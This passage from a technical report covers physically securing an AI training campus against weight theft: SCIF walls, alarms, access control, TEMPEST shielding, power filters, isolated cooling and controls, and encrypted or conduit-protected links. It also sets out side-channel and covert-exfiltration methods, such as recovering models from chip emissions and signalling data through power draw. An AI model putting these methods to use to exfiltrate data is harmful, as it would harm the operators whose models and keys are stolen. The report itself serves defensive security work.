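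But 15 minutes may be long enough for an intruder to steal a model's weights. Pulling out a storage drive takes less than a minute. Copying a two-terabyte model in 15 minutes requires 2.2 gigabytes per second, which a fast solid-state drive can sustain, although the intruder would first need to get into the computer. Guards who arrived on time might catch the thief on the way out, or they might find the drive already gone. The stored weights therefore need to be encrypted as a backup to the alarm.

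The allowance for security in depth makes this problem worse because it can give guards three times as long to respond, even if the outer fence has no sensors. A commercial operator should add detection at the fence before using the longer response time.

### Access control

Access control determines who can enter while a SCIF is in use. The Tech Spec's ideal method is a person with SCI access at the entrance who recognizes everyone by sight. This could work for a building with a few dozen regular technicians. Otherwise, an automated system must check two of three things: a badge, a personal code of at least four random digits, and a physical characteristic such as a fingerprint. It may admit no more than one unauthorized person in 10,000 and reject no more than one authorized person in 1,000.

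An access control system can't secure an empty SCIF, so the last person to leave must set the alarm and lock the combination lock, and the next crew must unlock it and turn off the alarm. If each hall were a separate SCIF with only occasional visits, technicians would have to do this every time. A single SCIF covering the whole building, with a permanently staffed control room, would rarely be empty. Its alarm system could keep the hall sensors on while the control room sensors were off, because the Tech Spec requires control units that can do this.

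Cameras are a more serious conflict. The Department of Defense does not allow them inside the perimeter or anywhere with a view into it. The Tech Spec allows video as part of the alarm system if the accrediting official approves it and the operator takes suitable precautions. Unlike an office, a data hall has very few documents or screens that a camera could record, and its greatest physical risk is probably an employee who tampers with a rack. Aisle cameras would help detect that, so an operator would have good reason to request an exception.

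### Phones and other portable devices

The Tech Spec allows personal devices in SCIFs under certain conditions, although in practice they are usually banned. Within the United States, an accrediting official may allow a device after a risk assessment if its risk is low, or if precautions can make it low. Each intelligence agency makes its own decisions, which don't bind the others.

| Risk | Examples | Treatment in a US SCIF |
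|---|---|---|
| Low | Calculators, receive-only pagers | The official may allow them without precautions |
| Medium | Voice-only cell phones, tablets, devices with microphones | The official may allow them with precautions, such as physically disabling the recorder |
| High | Smartphones, cameras, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices | The official may allow government or contractor devices for official work, if precautions reduce the risk to low |

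Medical devices have a separate approval process. Personally owned devices may never process SCI. For phones that must stay outside, the Department of Defense calls for lockable metal cabinets near the primary entrance, at least 10 feet from equipment that processes unencrypted national security information.

An office SCIF restricts phones mainly because they can record conversations and photograph screens. In a data hall, the greater concern is that a phone or pocket-sized drive could carry model weights out or malicious software in. The Tech Spec already lists thumb drives and other devices with USB connections as restricted, so the existing rule covers this threat.

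However, technicians need some electronics. They may use laptops to diagnose faults and handheld scanners to track parts. The simplest arrangement is for the operator to own these tools, remove their wireless hardware and keep them permanently inside the perimeter.

### Common faults at inspection

The Department of Defense publishes examples of unacceptable walls and a checklist for inspectors. Together with the Tech Spec's alarm tests, these indicate where builders are likely to make mistakes. The Department does not report how often SCIFs fail inspection.

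| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The wall is not sealed to the floor or roof deck | A visible gap along the edge, often above the ceiling tiles, or a failed sound test |
| The builder finished and painted only the part below the ceiling | Bare drywall and open seams higher up, where a later break-in would be hard to notice |
| Sealant is missing around a pipe or duct | A gap around the opening, on one or both sides |
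| A large duct has no bars or no inspection port | Nothing across the duct, or no way to look inside it |
| An outlet box or fire extinguisher cabinet is set into a soundproofed wall | A recess in the wall, where there is less material to block sound |
| A door does not seal properly | The door fails a sound test that the adjoining wall passes |
| A door switch or motion sensor responds too slowly | The door opens by more than its thickness without an alarm, or the sensor misses too many of the walking tests |

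Several of these faults are easy to miss once a building is finished. The Department of Defense recommends photographing the studs, insulation, reinforcement and duct bars before drywall covers them, and keeping the space on both sides of the perimeter as clear as possible for later inspections. Keeping that space clear could be difficult in a data hall, where cable trays and coolant pipes both need room near the ceiling. Each time the operator adds a cable through the wall, someone has to seal the new hole, and the SCIF's security officer must tell the accrediting official about any change that affects the SCIF's security.

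## Controlling electromagnetic emanations

A drywall partition stops people but lets radio waves through. Every computer emits faint signals, and some of them vary with the data it is processing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of these signals. *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service memorandum that Senator Ron Wyden published, traces their discovery to Bell Labs in World War II. An engineer testing an encrypting teletypewriter noticed that an oscilloscope some distance away reacted to it, and found he could read the original message from the oscilloscope's display.

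Much of the subject is still classified. Two of the most useful public documents date from 1994 and 1995, and the National Security Agency (NSA) released them only after an appeal under the Freedom of Information Act.

### How signals leave a building

A changing electric current produces electromagnetic fields that spread outward. Processors draw more current for some operations than for others, so their fields carry traces of the processors' work. According to Jaikaran and Benson, a well-placed antenna can pick up these signals from as far as a mile away if there is little interference. Most of the modern examples they list involve keyboards and screens, which are rare in a data hall.

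Signals can also leave along metal. Changes in a processor's current travel back along its power cable. Pipes and ducts near the equipment can pick up a signal and carry it through the wall. TEMPEST specialists call these accidental carriers "fortuitous conductors." A liquid-cooled hall has many, including coolant pipes, sprinkler pipes and cable trays.

### Distance, shielding, filtering and separation

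Engineers use decibels (dB) to measure how much a signal weakens. Every 20 dB of reduction divides the field strength by 10, so a reduction of 100 dB leaves one part in 100,000 of the original strength.

**Distance** weakens emanations at no extra cost if the site already has the land. The strength of a radio wave is inversely proportional to distance, so a listener 100 meters away receives a signal 40 dB weaker than one at 1 meter. Low-frequency magnetic fields from a small source fall with the cube of distance, so they weaken by about 120 dB over the same range.

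**Shielding** surrounds the equipment, or the room, with metal. The metal reflects and absorbs the waves, but any gap lets some of them out.

**Filtering** deals with the cables that have to pass through the shield. A power filter lets the 60-hertz supply through and blocks the faster variations that could carry information.

**Separation of red from black** keeps signals from passing between cables inside the room. Red equipment and lines carry unencrypted protected information, while black ones carry none, or only encrypted information. *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995) was published by NSTISSC, the interagency committee then responsible for securing government communications. One set of its recommendations calls for 50 centimeters between a red processor and any black equipment or power line, and the same distance between the processor and black wires or fortuitous conductors that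 leave the controlled area.

A rack of accelerators can't follow that rule literally because its power supply runs straight into it. The whole rack would have to count as red, and the power line would become black only beyond a filter. Smaller connections are easy to overlook, such as a copper wire that may run from a leak detector under the rack to the building's cooling controls, which are black. Optical fiber would avoid the problem if the cable has no metal strengthening wire.

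Encryption only partly protects model weights from leaking through emanations. Jaikaran and Benson point out that emanations from encrypted data reveal only the encrypted version, but an accelerator normally has to decrypt the weights before it can use them.

### The TEMPEST review

A Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA), a government employee, decides which of these remedies a facility needs. NSTISSC lists the main considerations as the equipment's emissions, cable placement, stray conductors, how much of those emissions the building blocks, and the amount of inspectable space. Inspectable space is the area around the equipment where an eavesdropper could not practically operate, or where the occupant has legal authority to find and remove a listening device.

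The committee's guidance combines the emissions of the equipment with the size of this space:

| Equipment | Under 20 m of inspectable space | 20 to 100 m | Over 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest emissions in laboratory tests | Standard precautions | Standard precautions | Standard precautions |
| Moderate emissions | Possible TEMPEST hazard | Standard precautions | Standard precautions |
| All other red equipment | Possible TEMPEST hazard | Possible TEMPEST hazard | Standard precautions |

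Commercial accelerators without TEMPEST testing belong in the bottom row, so they would need more than 100 meters to avoid the warning. The example campus could provide that. If its eight buildings, each 100 by 200 meters, stood in two columns of four with 50-meter gaps, a 100-meter margin on every side would bring the site to about 49 hectares, or 120 acres. The company would have to control the land in the margin, because it has no right to search vans parked on a public road.

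This is why SCIFs don't all need shielding. A small office that shares a wall with another tenant has almost no inspectable space, while a building in the middle of a military base may have hundreds of meters. The rules in force leave the decision to the CTTA, so Jaikaran and Benson are too broad in describing shielding as a feature of SCIFs in general. NSTISSC tells builders to consult the CTTA during initial planning and to commit no money without the CTTA's agreement, because they might otherwise buy expensive measures they don't need or omit ones they do.

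CTTAs are hard to reach. Chance writes in *An Adamo security expert explains what the DIA RF memo says* that he has communicated directly with only one CTTA while consulting on hundreds of SCIF projects, and that CTTAs' guidance varies from project to project. A private AI company has no CTTA unless a government customer supplies one.

### The shielding order that lasted four days

Agencies have tried to replace these individual decisions with a general rule. In November 2022, according to Chance, the Defense Intelligence Agency announced in a letter that all existing and future SCIFs must have approved radio-frequency shielding on their floors, ceilings, walls, windows and doors. It withdrew the letter four days later, but warned that projects should plan for shielding or face higher costs later. In July 2023 the Navy ordered shielding for its new SCIFs and those undergoing renovation.

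The January 2025 memorandum on modernizing SCIFs revived the idea. The Security Industry Association (2026) attributes it to China and Russia's growing skill at intercepting electronic communications. Builders then began quoting specific figures. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) tells clients that SCIFs must achieve at least 40 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz "under the new ICD 705 guidelines", although it also calls the changes "upcoming". Version 1.5.1 of the Tech Spec is still in force, so the 40 dB figure is best treated as a guess about the next edition.

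### A foil-lined wall and a full enclosure

Where a CTTA does call for shielding, the Tech Spec shows how to add a layer of metal foil to an ordinary wall. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine* by an employee of the shielding manufacturer ETS-Lindgren, explains the limits of this design. The foil sits between two layers of drywall, where screws for the outer layer puncture it, and extends six to eight inches along the floor and ceiling. The design includes no shielded doors or power filters, and most pipes and ducts pass through untreated. The Tech Spec doesn't specify how much signal the foil must block.

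A full enclosure is a sealed, six-sided metal box built to NSA 94-106, the *National Security Agency Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994). The Tech Spec does not refer to this standard, but an article in In Compliance Magazine reports that project documents often cite the two together as if they were equivalent. The article was written by someone with a commercial interest in selling full enclosures, but its physical argument is sound, because a box with two foil walls and an unshielded roof still leaks through the roof.

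*Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), by Krieger Specialty Products, a maker of shielded doors, lists the limits in NSA 94-106 alongside those in NSA 73-2A, an older specification for foil enclosures. Plane waves are radio waves that have traveled well away from their source.

| Field | Frequency | NSA 94-106 | NSA 73-2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 1 kHz | 20 dB | 10 dB |
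| Magnetic | 10 kHz | 56 dB | 20 dB |
| Magnetic | 100 kHz | 90 dB | 30 dB |
| Magnetic | 1 MHz | 100 dB | 40 dB |
| Electric | 1 kHz | 70 dB | None listed |
| Electric | 10 kHz to 10 MHz | 100 dB | 50 dB |
| Plane wave | 100 MHz to 1 GHz | 100 dB | 50 dB |
| Plane wave | 10 GHz | 100 dB | None listed |

NSA 94-106 requires power filters to provide 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, but this figure doesn't apply to the whole enclosure. At 1 kHz, the enclosure has to attenuate magnetic fields by only 20 dB. The limit is lower there because slowly changing magnetic fields pass easily through thin metal. Distance makes up for much of the difference, since these fields fade fastest.

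In the acceptance test, testers place a transmitting antenna on one side of the shield and a receiver on the other, and measure around the door frame, ducts, filters and accessible joints. They must also take at least one measurement for every 180 square feet of surface, including the floor and ceiling. The worst reading becomes the rating of the entire enclosure, which must then hold that rating for five years without anyone retightening its bolts.

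### Getting air and water through the shield

A metal tube that is narrow enough can pass air while blocking radio waves. A round tube blocks waves below a cutoff frequency, which in gigahertz is about 176 divided by the tube's diameter in millimeters. Far below the cutoff, the tube weakens waves by about 32 dB for every length equal to its diameter.

Honeycomb vents use this effect. A cell 5 millimeters across has a cutoff of about 35 GHz. It attenuates a 10 GHz signal by slightly less than 32 dB per diameter of length, so it needs to be about 16 millimeters long to reach 100 dB. A real panel would be somewhat deeper because many cells leak side by side. The panels are simple, but covering the 350 square meters of intake estimated earlier for an air-cooled hall would take about 16 million cells.

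Pipes are harder to shield because an empty pipe 300 millimeters across blocks only waves below about 0.6 GHz, which is well within the range that NSA 94-106 covers. Filling the pipe with water lowers this cutoff to about 65 MHz, because radio waves are about nine times shorter in water than in air.

However, water also absorbs radio waves, especially at high frequencies. At room temperature, about 3 centimeters of pure water absorb 100 dB at 10 GHz. The same absorption takes two or three meters at 1 GHz and nearly 30 meters at 300 MHz. A wide water pipe is therefore a poor shield between roughly 65 MHz and 1 GHz, unless a long section of it is metal and bonded to the enclosure.

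The solution is to divide the flow among narrower tubes where it crosses the shield. A 20-millimeter tube full of water has a cutoff near 1 GHz. The tube's narrowness provides most of the attenuation below that frequency, while the water absorbs most of the signal above it. A bundle one to two meters long, depending on the water's temperature, should provide 100 dB of attenuation at every frequency. In each direction, a hall needs about 0.3 square meters of pipe cross-section, or about 950 tubes. The tubes would add little resistance to the flow, but they could clog, and installers would have to weld or otherwise seal each one to the shield.

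No metal can run through these tubes, because even one copper wire makes a tube act like a television cable, which carries low frequencies.

### Power through filters

A 130-kilowatt rack on a 415-volt three-phase supply draws about 181 amperes on each phase. This is 130,000 watts divided by 415 volts and by the square root of three, assuming the current and voltage rise and fall together. Each phase must pass through a filter that can carry that current continuously.

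The filters are large because they must block low frequencies. NSA 94-106 requires 100 dB of attenuation at 1 kHz, about 17 times the frequency of the power supply. The specification allows each filter to drop up to 2 percent of the voltage. When tested after ten hours at full load, the filter's case may be no more than 25°C warmer than the room. If the full 2 percent were lost as heat, the filters would waste 2.6 kilowatts per rack, or 16 megawatts across the campus.

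A data hall with 192 racks draws about 35,000 amperes per phase at 415 volts. If each filter carried 400 amperes, the hall would need 87 three-phase filter sets. Supplying the hall at 13,800 volts would reduce the current to about 1,050 amperes, but the transformers would have to be inside the shield, and the filters would need to withstand the higher voltage.

The power draw of a training cluster can rise and fall as the accelerators alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Many of these swings are much slower than 1 kHz, so they would pass through even good filters. Someone monitoring the supply might learn when a run started or how long each step took, but not the values of the weights.

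### Shielding racks or shielding halls

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) requires both radio-frequency shielding around each Red Zone and shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106 for the systems in a Weight Enclave that process protected models. Its appendix leaves open whether the racks need the full specification or a reduced one.

If weights were present throughout the example campus, the rack rule would apply to all 6,150 racks. The comparison below assumes racks 0.6 meters wide, 1.2 meters deep and 2.3 meters high, and halls 50 meters by 100 meters with walls 8 meters high.

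| | Every rack | Every hall |
|---|---|---|
| Separate enclosures | 6,150 | 32 |
| Shielded surface | About 60,000 m² | About 400,000 m² |
| Minimum test points, besides doors and openings | About 24,600 | About 23,700 |
| Three-phase filter sets | 6,150 at 181 A | About 2,800 at 400 A |
| Effect of a repair | Opens the shield | Leaves the shield closed if the entrance has two doors |

Shielded racks need much less metal, but each one needs its own door seals, filters, coolant tubes and fiber openings. Technicians would open each rack six or seven times a year just to replace accelerators. Each time, they would have to either shut down all 72 accelerators first or let the rack run unshielded while they worked. Dirt or a bent seal could also ruin a rack's shielding, and nobody would know until the next test.

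Shielding a whole hall avoids most of this trouble, but builders must plan the shielding much earlier. Krieger Specialty Products advises testing a shield before interior finishes cover it, so that workers can still reach any leaks. A hall's shield also includes the floor, which would be very hard to add once the racks were in place.

A reduced specification would make either option easier. Krieger reports that foil enclosures exceed 50 dB when new, compared with 100 dB for modular panels and 120 dB for welded rooms, and that all of them degrade over time. At 50 dB, filters and door seals would be considerably simpler. A honeycomb vent could also be half as deep, though this saves little.

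The draft also has a gap in its references. Thiergart and colleagues base the Red Zone shielding on TEMPEST/1-92, which NSTISSC lists as a set of laboratory tests for equipment. Those tests can show how much a device emits, but a builder also needs to know how much the building must block, which depends on the device and the distance to the fence. Under government rules, a CTTA decides this. The draft lets a company's chief security officer stand in for the accrediting official, but its list of substitutions includes none for the CTTA.

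### What experiments on AI chips have recovered

AI chips leak information about the models they run. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath and colleagues measured the electromagnetic emissions of an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots and cameras. They recovered weights from convolutional networks, a type of model common in image recognition. They assumed an attacker with full physical control of the device.

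*Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* (Maia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a cheap magnetic sensor beside a graphics card's power cable could reveal a network's structure. In *TPUXtract* (2024), Kurian and colleagues placed a probe on top of Google's Edge TPU, a low-power accelerator, and recovered the model's design, including the type and size of each layer, with 99.91 percent accuracy. They did not recover the weights. Xiao and colleagues reported in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026) that they could identify model designs from several meters away.

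None of these experiments recovered the weights of a large language model, and a data hall would be a much harder target. Moving from 1 centimeter to 100 meters away weakens a signal by at least 80 dB. If the other 13,800 accelerators in the hall produced unrelated signals of similar strength, they would add about 41 dB of noise. An eavesdropper at the fence would therefore have a signal-to-noise ratio about 120 dB lower than a researcher with a probe on a single chip, before counting the walls. Jaikaran and Benson likewise describe distance and masking by many machines running at once as side benefits of cloud data centers.

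That estimate may not hold, because an eavesdropper can average repeated measurements, and a million repetitions could recover up to 60 dB. Averaging would be difficult during training, when the weights change at every step, but a finished model may use the same weights for months. The accelerators in a cluster also coordinate the timing of their work, so their signals may be more correlated than the calculation assumes.

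Encryption keys are much more exposed than model weights because they are so small. An eavesdropper who could extract 1,000 bits per second without error would need about a quarter of a second for a 32-byte key, but about 500 years for two terabytes of model weights.

### Whether shielding deserves priority

Advocates of shielding emphasize that eavesdropping is passive. An attacker who only listens doesn't have to risk detection by placing malicious software on a machine, so the victim may never find out. The Cipher Brief published an essay from a university program arguing that Americans have repeatedly forgotten this threat. Its main example is the discovery that Soviet agents had bugged typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow, with the earliest device dating from 1976. The bugs sensed the movement of the keys and transmitted the text by radio.

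The typewriters are weak evidence about unintentional leaks because someone had tampered with them. They still support shielding, because a metal enclosure would also block signals from a transmitter hidden in a delivered component. This may be a better argument for shielding a hall than the accelerators' own emissions.

The case against starting with shielding is that attackers usually have easier options. Jaikaran and Benson conclude that ordinary cyberattacks give direct access to data so often that attackers need indirect collection only in unusual circumstances. They also note that little is known about how well attacks demonstrated in laboratories work in real conditions. Money spent on shielding is also unavailable for securing networks or vetting staff.

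The government has overspent on TEMPEST before. According to a declassified defense memorandum on the CIA website, TEMPEST measures often went far beyond national policy and imposed "unwarranted costs". The memorandum ended them for Confidential information and required a clear and compelling need at the Secret level. Spending too little is also possible, since outsiders have little evidence about how well current protections work. Jaikaran and Benson found no uniform policy across the federal government, and the last public audit they identified, from 1986, apparently did not assess whether the measures worked. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Ron Wyden released a letter asking the Government Accountability Office to investigate.

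For the example campus, the evidence supports shielding a small room for the key servers rather than 6,150 racks. The room would need only modest filters and pipes because it uses little power or cooling, and it would protect the secrets that are easiest to steal by radio. The data halls could rely on distance and filtered power until someone has measured their emissions. Because a campus of eight buildings usually opens in stages, the company could measure the first hall at full load, at the fence and on the outgoing pipes and cables, before pouring the floors of later halls.

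## Power, cooling and network connections across the boundary

Each building on the example campus needs 125 megawatts of electricity and cooling to match. It also needs water for fighting fires, controls for its pumps and valves, and optical fiber to the other seven buildings. Most of the equipment that provides these services can stay outside the boundary if each connection is suitably isolated.

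| Service | What can stay outside | Isolation at the boundary | What an attacker who controls the outside part could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Substation, switchgear, transformers | Filters, automatic breakers and short-term batteries inside | Cut the power, supply damaging voltages, monitor total power use |
| Backup power | Generators and fuel | Same as grid power | Make the backup fail when the grid does |
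| Coolant | Chillers, cooling towers, outer pumps | Heat exchanger between two separate loops | Stop the cooling and force a shutdown |
| Fire suppression | Water tanks and pumps | One valved pipe with a non-metallic section | Disable the sprinklers |
| Building controls | Controllers for the outside plant | Separate networks, with a one-way link at most | Send false readings |
| Fiber | Only the cable | Protected conduit, encryption or both | Cut the cable, or copy any unencrypted traffic |

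### Cooling water

A heat exchanger is a stack of thin metal plates, with warm water from the racks (the inner loop) on one side of each plate and cooler water from the plant (the outer loop) on the other. Heat passes through the metal but water doesn't, so crews can drain or repair the outer loop without touching the water that reaches the accelerators. If someone put a corrosive chemical into the outer loop, it would have to eat through the plates to reach the inner loop.

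Many liquid-cooled halls already have an exchanger between the rack coolant and the building's water, and placing it at the boundary takes little extra power. Adding a second exchanger takes more, because the outer loop might have to run 3°C colder to remove the same heat. If the campus's chillers drew 80 megawatts on a hot day and each degree of extra cooling raised that by 2.5 percent, the extra load would be 6 megawatts. Pumping water through the added exchangers would take nearly 3 megawatts more, assuming a pressure loss of half a bar on each side.

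Exchangers clog, so each hall needs at least one spare. To clean an exchanger, a crew unbolts its plates, which exposes both loops. If the exchangers are outside the wall, crews without clearances can do this work, but they could also tamper with the inner coolant. A company worried mainly about theft could accept that risk because the coolant contains no secret information. If sabotage is a serious concern, the exchangers should be inside, and the crews need escorts.

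An exchanger doesn't help if an attacker turns off the cooling. At full load, about 0.6 cubic meters of water flows through each hall's racks every second. An inner loop holding 60 cubic meters would warm by 10°C within 100 seconds. Accelerators normally slow down or switch off when they overheat, so the likely result is lost work rather than ruined hardware. A tank inside the boundary with another 180 cubic meters would add five minutes, which might be enough to save the state of a training run and shut down properly. The inner pumps would need their own batteries.

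### Grid power and generators

Fuel deliveries for backup generators bring a lot of outside traffic. Full backup for the campus would take more than 330 generators of 3 megawatts each, which would burn about 6.5 million liters of diesel a day, or more than 200 tanker loads. If the generators and fuel tanks are outside the boundary, the tanker drivers don't need to cross it. Since a training run can resume from its last saved copy, the operator could limit backup power to storage, security systems and enough cooling for a safe shutdown.

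Transformers outside the wall deliver power at low voltage, so each hall's full 35,000 amperes per phase must cross the boundary through filters. With typical copper cables, every extra 20 meters would waste about 0.35 percent of the power, or nearly 3 megawatts across the campus. Transformers inside would need fewer and thinner cables through the wall, but electricians would have to enter to service them. The best compromise is probably to put the transformers directly against the outside of the wall.

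Redundancy is harder to reconcile with the SCIF rules. Data centers often have two independent power feeds in case one fails. A single entry point, which the Tech Spec prefers, would put both feeds within reach of the same fire or saboteur. An operator with a government sponsor should ask the accrediting official to approve two entry points on different sides of the building.

An attacker who controlled the outside switchgear could turn the power on and off repeatedly or supply the wrong voltage. Breakers inside the boundary can disconnect the hall automatically without a network connection. Five minutes of battery power for one hall's racks would take about 2.1 megawatt-hours of storage.

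The power supply could also carry stolen data. Malicious software inside the hall could vary the accelerators' workload to encode data, and an accomplice could read the pattern at the outside meter. At one bit per second, a 32-byte encryption key would take just over four minutes to send, while two terabytes of weights would take about 500,000 years. Batteries that smooth the power draw would make this harder. Storing keys in hardware that ordinary software can't read is a better defense, and the SL5 Standard already requires it for accelerators in a Weight Enclave.

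### Fire suppression

The tanks and pumps for sprinklers can stay outside the boundary, with only a water pipe crossing it. Gas systems, which put out fires without wetting the equipment, need no supply pipe across the boundary if their cylinders are inside. However, technicians then have to enter to inspect the cylinders, and a tightly sealed hall needs a vent through the perimeter to relieve the pressure when the gas discharges.

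The fire alarm panel should be inside the boundary, because anyone who could trigger a false alarm could empty the building, and fire codes may require some doors to unlock during an alarm. The panel still has to notify the fire department, but it can do that through an electrical contact that is either open or closed, without a data connection.

### Building controls

Computers that run pumps, chillers and similar machinery are a form of operational technology (OT). Contractors often service this equipment over remote connections, which an attacker could also use to get in. The safest layout has one control network for equipment inside the boundary and another for equipment outside it. The operator then has to maintain two sets of controllers, workstations and spare parts, and an engineer investigating a fault can't see the whole system from one screen.

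The two networks may not need to communicate. As the racks produce more heat, the water returning to the plant gets warmer, and the chillers can increase their output based only on a thermometer on the outer loop. The disadvantage is that cooling would lag behind demand, because the racks' power draw can change within seconds while a chiller may take minutes to respond. The water temperature would therefore vary more, or the operator would have to run the plant with extra capacity.

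Advance notice of load changes would reduce this delay. A one-way link can provide it, using a fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The direction matters. A link that carries plant readings into the building can't leak secrets, though an attacker could send false readings through it. An outward link prevents the outside plant from sending anything in, but it gives stolen data a way out. For example, a thousand sensors that each reported four bytes every 10 seconds would send 400 bytes per second. That would take almost 160 years to carry two terabytes of weights but less than a second to carry a key. (RAND's authors propose one-way links for a different purpose in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), to protect finished models while people use them.)

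An outward link should therefore get its data from separate sensors on the pipes and power cables, not from the servers. Most servers contain a management processor, called a baseboard management controller, that already reports temperature, power draw and fan speed. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) warns that these processors can also change startup settings and install firmware, the low-level software that runs before the operating system. If the cooling system took its data from them, an attacker who broke into the cooling controls might reach the servers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends isolating management networks and giving them the highest level of protection. IAPS also lists them among the routes by which attackers could remove model weights.

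Even with complete separation, an attacker in the outside plant could cause a fault that requires a repair inside. An attacker who also controlled one of the contractor's technicians could use the repair to get that person into the building. Staff should check that a reported fault is real before they admit a repair crew.

### Plant that serves several protected areas

Under the SL5 Standard, no pipe, duct or cable may compromise the perimeter of a Red Zone. But Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several Red Zones share.

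Halls that share a cooling plant need less equipment. If each of four halls needs five cooling units and a spare, four separate plants would need 24 units. One shared plant could have 22, including two spares, and could cope with any two failures. But one successful attack on the shared plant can stop all four halls. Malicious software in one hall could also signal to another by warming the shared water, although this would be even slower than signaling through the power supply.

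Signaling between halls matters only if the halls have different levels of access, because otherwise it gives the software no advantage. With one perimeter around each building, the four halls in a building could reasonably share a plant, and each building could have its own. If buildings shared a plant, each would need its own heat exchanger, power filters and shutoff valves. The case for separate cooling is stronger when a Weight Enclave is next to less protected systems.

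### What NIST's draft covers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for civilian federal agencies, is writing guidance for AI data centers. The paper by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, is the first draft, dated July 27, 2026. It responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

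The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides a data center into four functional zones: computing, data storage, outside access, and management. It describes threats including malicious insiders, tampered hardware, compromised firmware, and leaks between customers who share machines. Its recommendations include extensive logging, checking every request even from inside the network, encrypting data during processing, and requiring human approval for critical actions.

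These recommendations are too general to design a building with, and they apply only to the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. In the draft, they discuss attacks on power and cooling mainly as a way to interrupt service. They note that regulated data sometimes requires physical isolation from other networks, but they don't explain how to achieve it.

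NIST accepted comments until September 25, 2026. In late August, the document history for Guo and Tomlinson's draft listed only the July version, and no revision appears to have followed by early October.

The promised work on facilities is at an early stage. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* workshop on July 22 and 23 included operational technology, construction, power and physical security among its topics. On September 21, NIST released a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026). The draft expands coverage to building control systems and is open for comment until November 30. The National Security Agency has also advised owners of operational technology in defense and national security settings to assume that an intruder may already be on the network, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. Both documents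 could help a data center designer, but neither is specifically about AI data centers.

SP 800-239 is voluntary for private companies. The law firm Wiley Rein warns in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the final version could become a condition of federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. SP 800-239 would not automatically apply to a data hall holding SCI, because NIST's standards cover national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems approve.

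### Protected conduit and encryption

A protected distribution system is a physically protected route for cables that carry sensitive information between secure areas. One type uses hardened conduit, such as steel pipe with sealed joints, so that anyone who reaches the cable must leave visible damage. Guards or technicians inspect it regularly. Another type has sensors that raise an alarm when someone disturbs the conduit. CNSSI 7003, a government instruction, sets the rules for both.

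Encryption can replace the conduit. If a device inside the SCIF encrypts the traffic before it leaves, someone who taps the cable gets only unreadable data. Thiergart and colleagues note that the ordinary SCIF rules require protected distribution only for unencrypted traffic. For classified information, the government must approve the encryption. The National Security Agency certifies the strongest approved devices, called Type 1 encryptors, for use by the government and its contractors.

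A private AI company without a government contract generally can't get Type 1 devices. The SL5 Standard instead requires encryptors validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a NIST standard for encryption equipment. Each connection between facilities must have at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether this is strong enough against the attackers they have in mind, and prefer Type 1 devices if the government will supply them.

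The draft also requires protected conduit for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. This is stricter than the normal SCIF rule. Installing the conduit is feasible on a campus but would be very difficult between cities, where the cable crosses land the company doesn't control.

### Traffic between the eight buildings

Whether encryptors can handle a training run depends on how much data the buildings exchange. In the Meta system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, each group of accelerators holds its own copy of the model, and the groups must combine their proposed weight changes after each step.

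For a model with one trillion weights, these changes take up two terabytes at two bytes each. Suppose the groups in each building first combine their results, and the buildings then exchange data around a ring. Each building divides its two terabytes into eight parts. It sends seven parts while the buildings add up their results and another seven while they distribute the totals. That comes to 14 parts of 0.25 terabytes, or 3.5 terabytes per step. If a step takes 20 seconds and the exchange can run the whole time, each building sends 1.4 terabits per second.

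Certified encryptors can already run at 100 gigabits per second in each direction. With half of the traffic going each way around the ring, each end of each link would need seven, or 14 with two in series. The ring has eight links and 16 ends, so the campus would need 224 encryptors. Other ways of training give very different totals:

| How the buildings exchange data | Traffic sent by each building | Encryptors on the campus |
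|---|---|---|
| Once every 100 steps, spread over the whole period | 14 gigabits per second | 32 |
| Every step, spread over 20 seconds | 1.4 terabits per second | 224 |
| Every step, within 2 seconds | 14 terabits per second | 2,240 |
| One-seventh of each accelerator's 400-gigabit connection | 3,100 terabits per second | About 500,000 |

In the last row's network, accelerators in different buildings work together almost as closely as those in the same hall. This network would need more encryptors than accelerators, so it is practical only with protected conduit or with encryption built into the chips and network cards. The first row needs very little equipment, but the copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, which may make training less effective.

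Encryptors also add a point of failure. When a secure encryptor breaks, it stops all traffic rather than sending data unencrypted. With two in series, a failure in either stops that path. An eighth pair at each end of each link would provide a spare, bringing the total to 256 devices in the 1.4-terabit case. The SL5 Standard also leaves open how best to provide this redundancy.

Protected conduit is much simpler on the example campus. The eight buildings are 50 meters apart, so a ring connecting them needs only 400 meters of outdoor conduit, or 800 meters with a second route for redundancy. The company controls all the land the conduit would cross. The company could also build solid, alarmed corridors between the buildings and treat the whole group as a single SCIF, but an insider in one building could then walk to the other seven.

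For this campus, conduit should be the first choice for protecting links within the site, and encryption in the chips or network cards can supplement it where the hardware allows. Separate encryptors make more sense for links that leave the site. Guo and Tomlinson warn that training across several data centers can expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept or alter the traffic.

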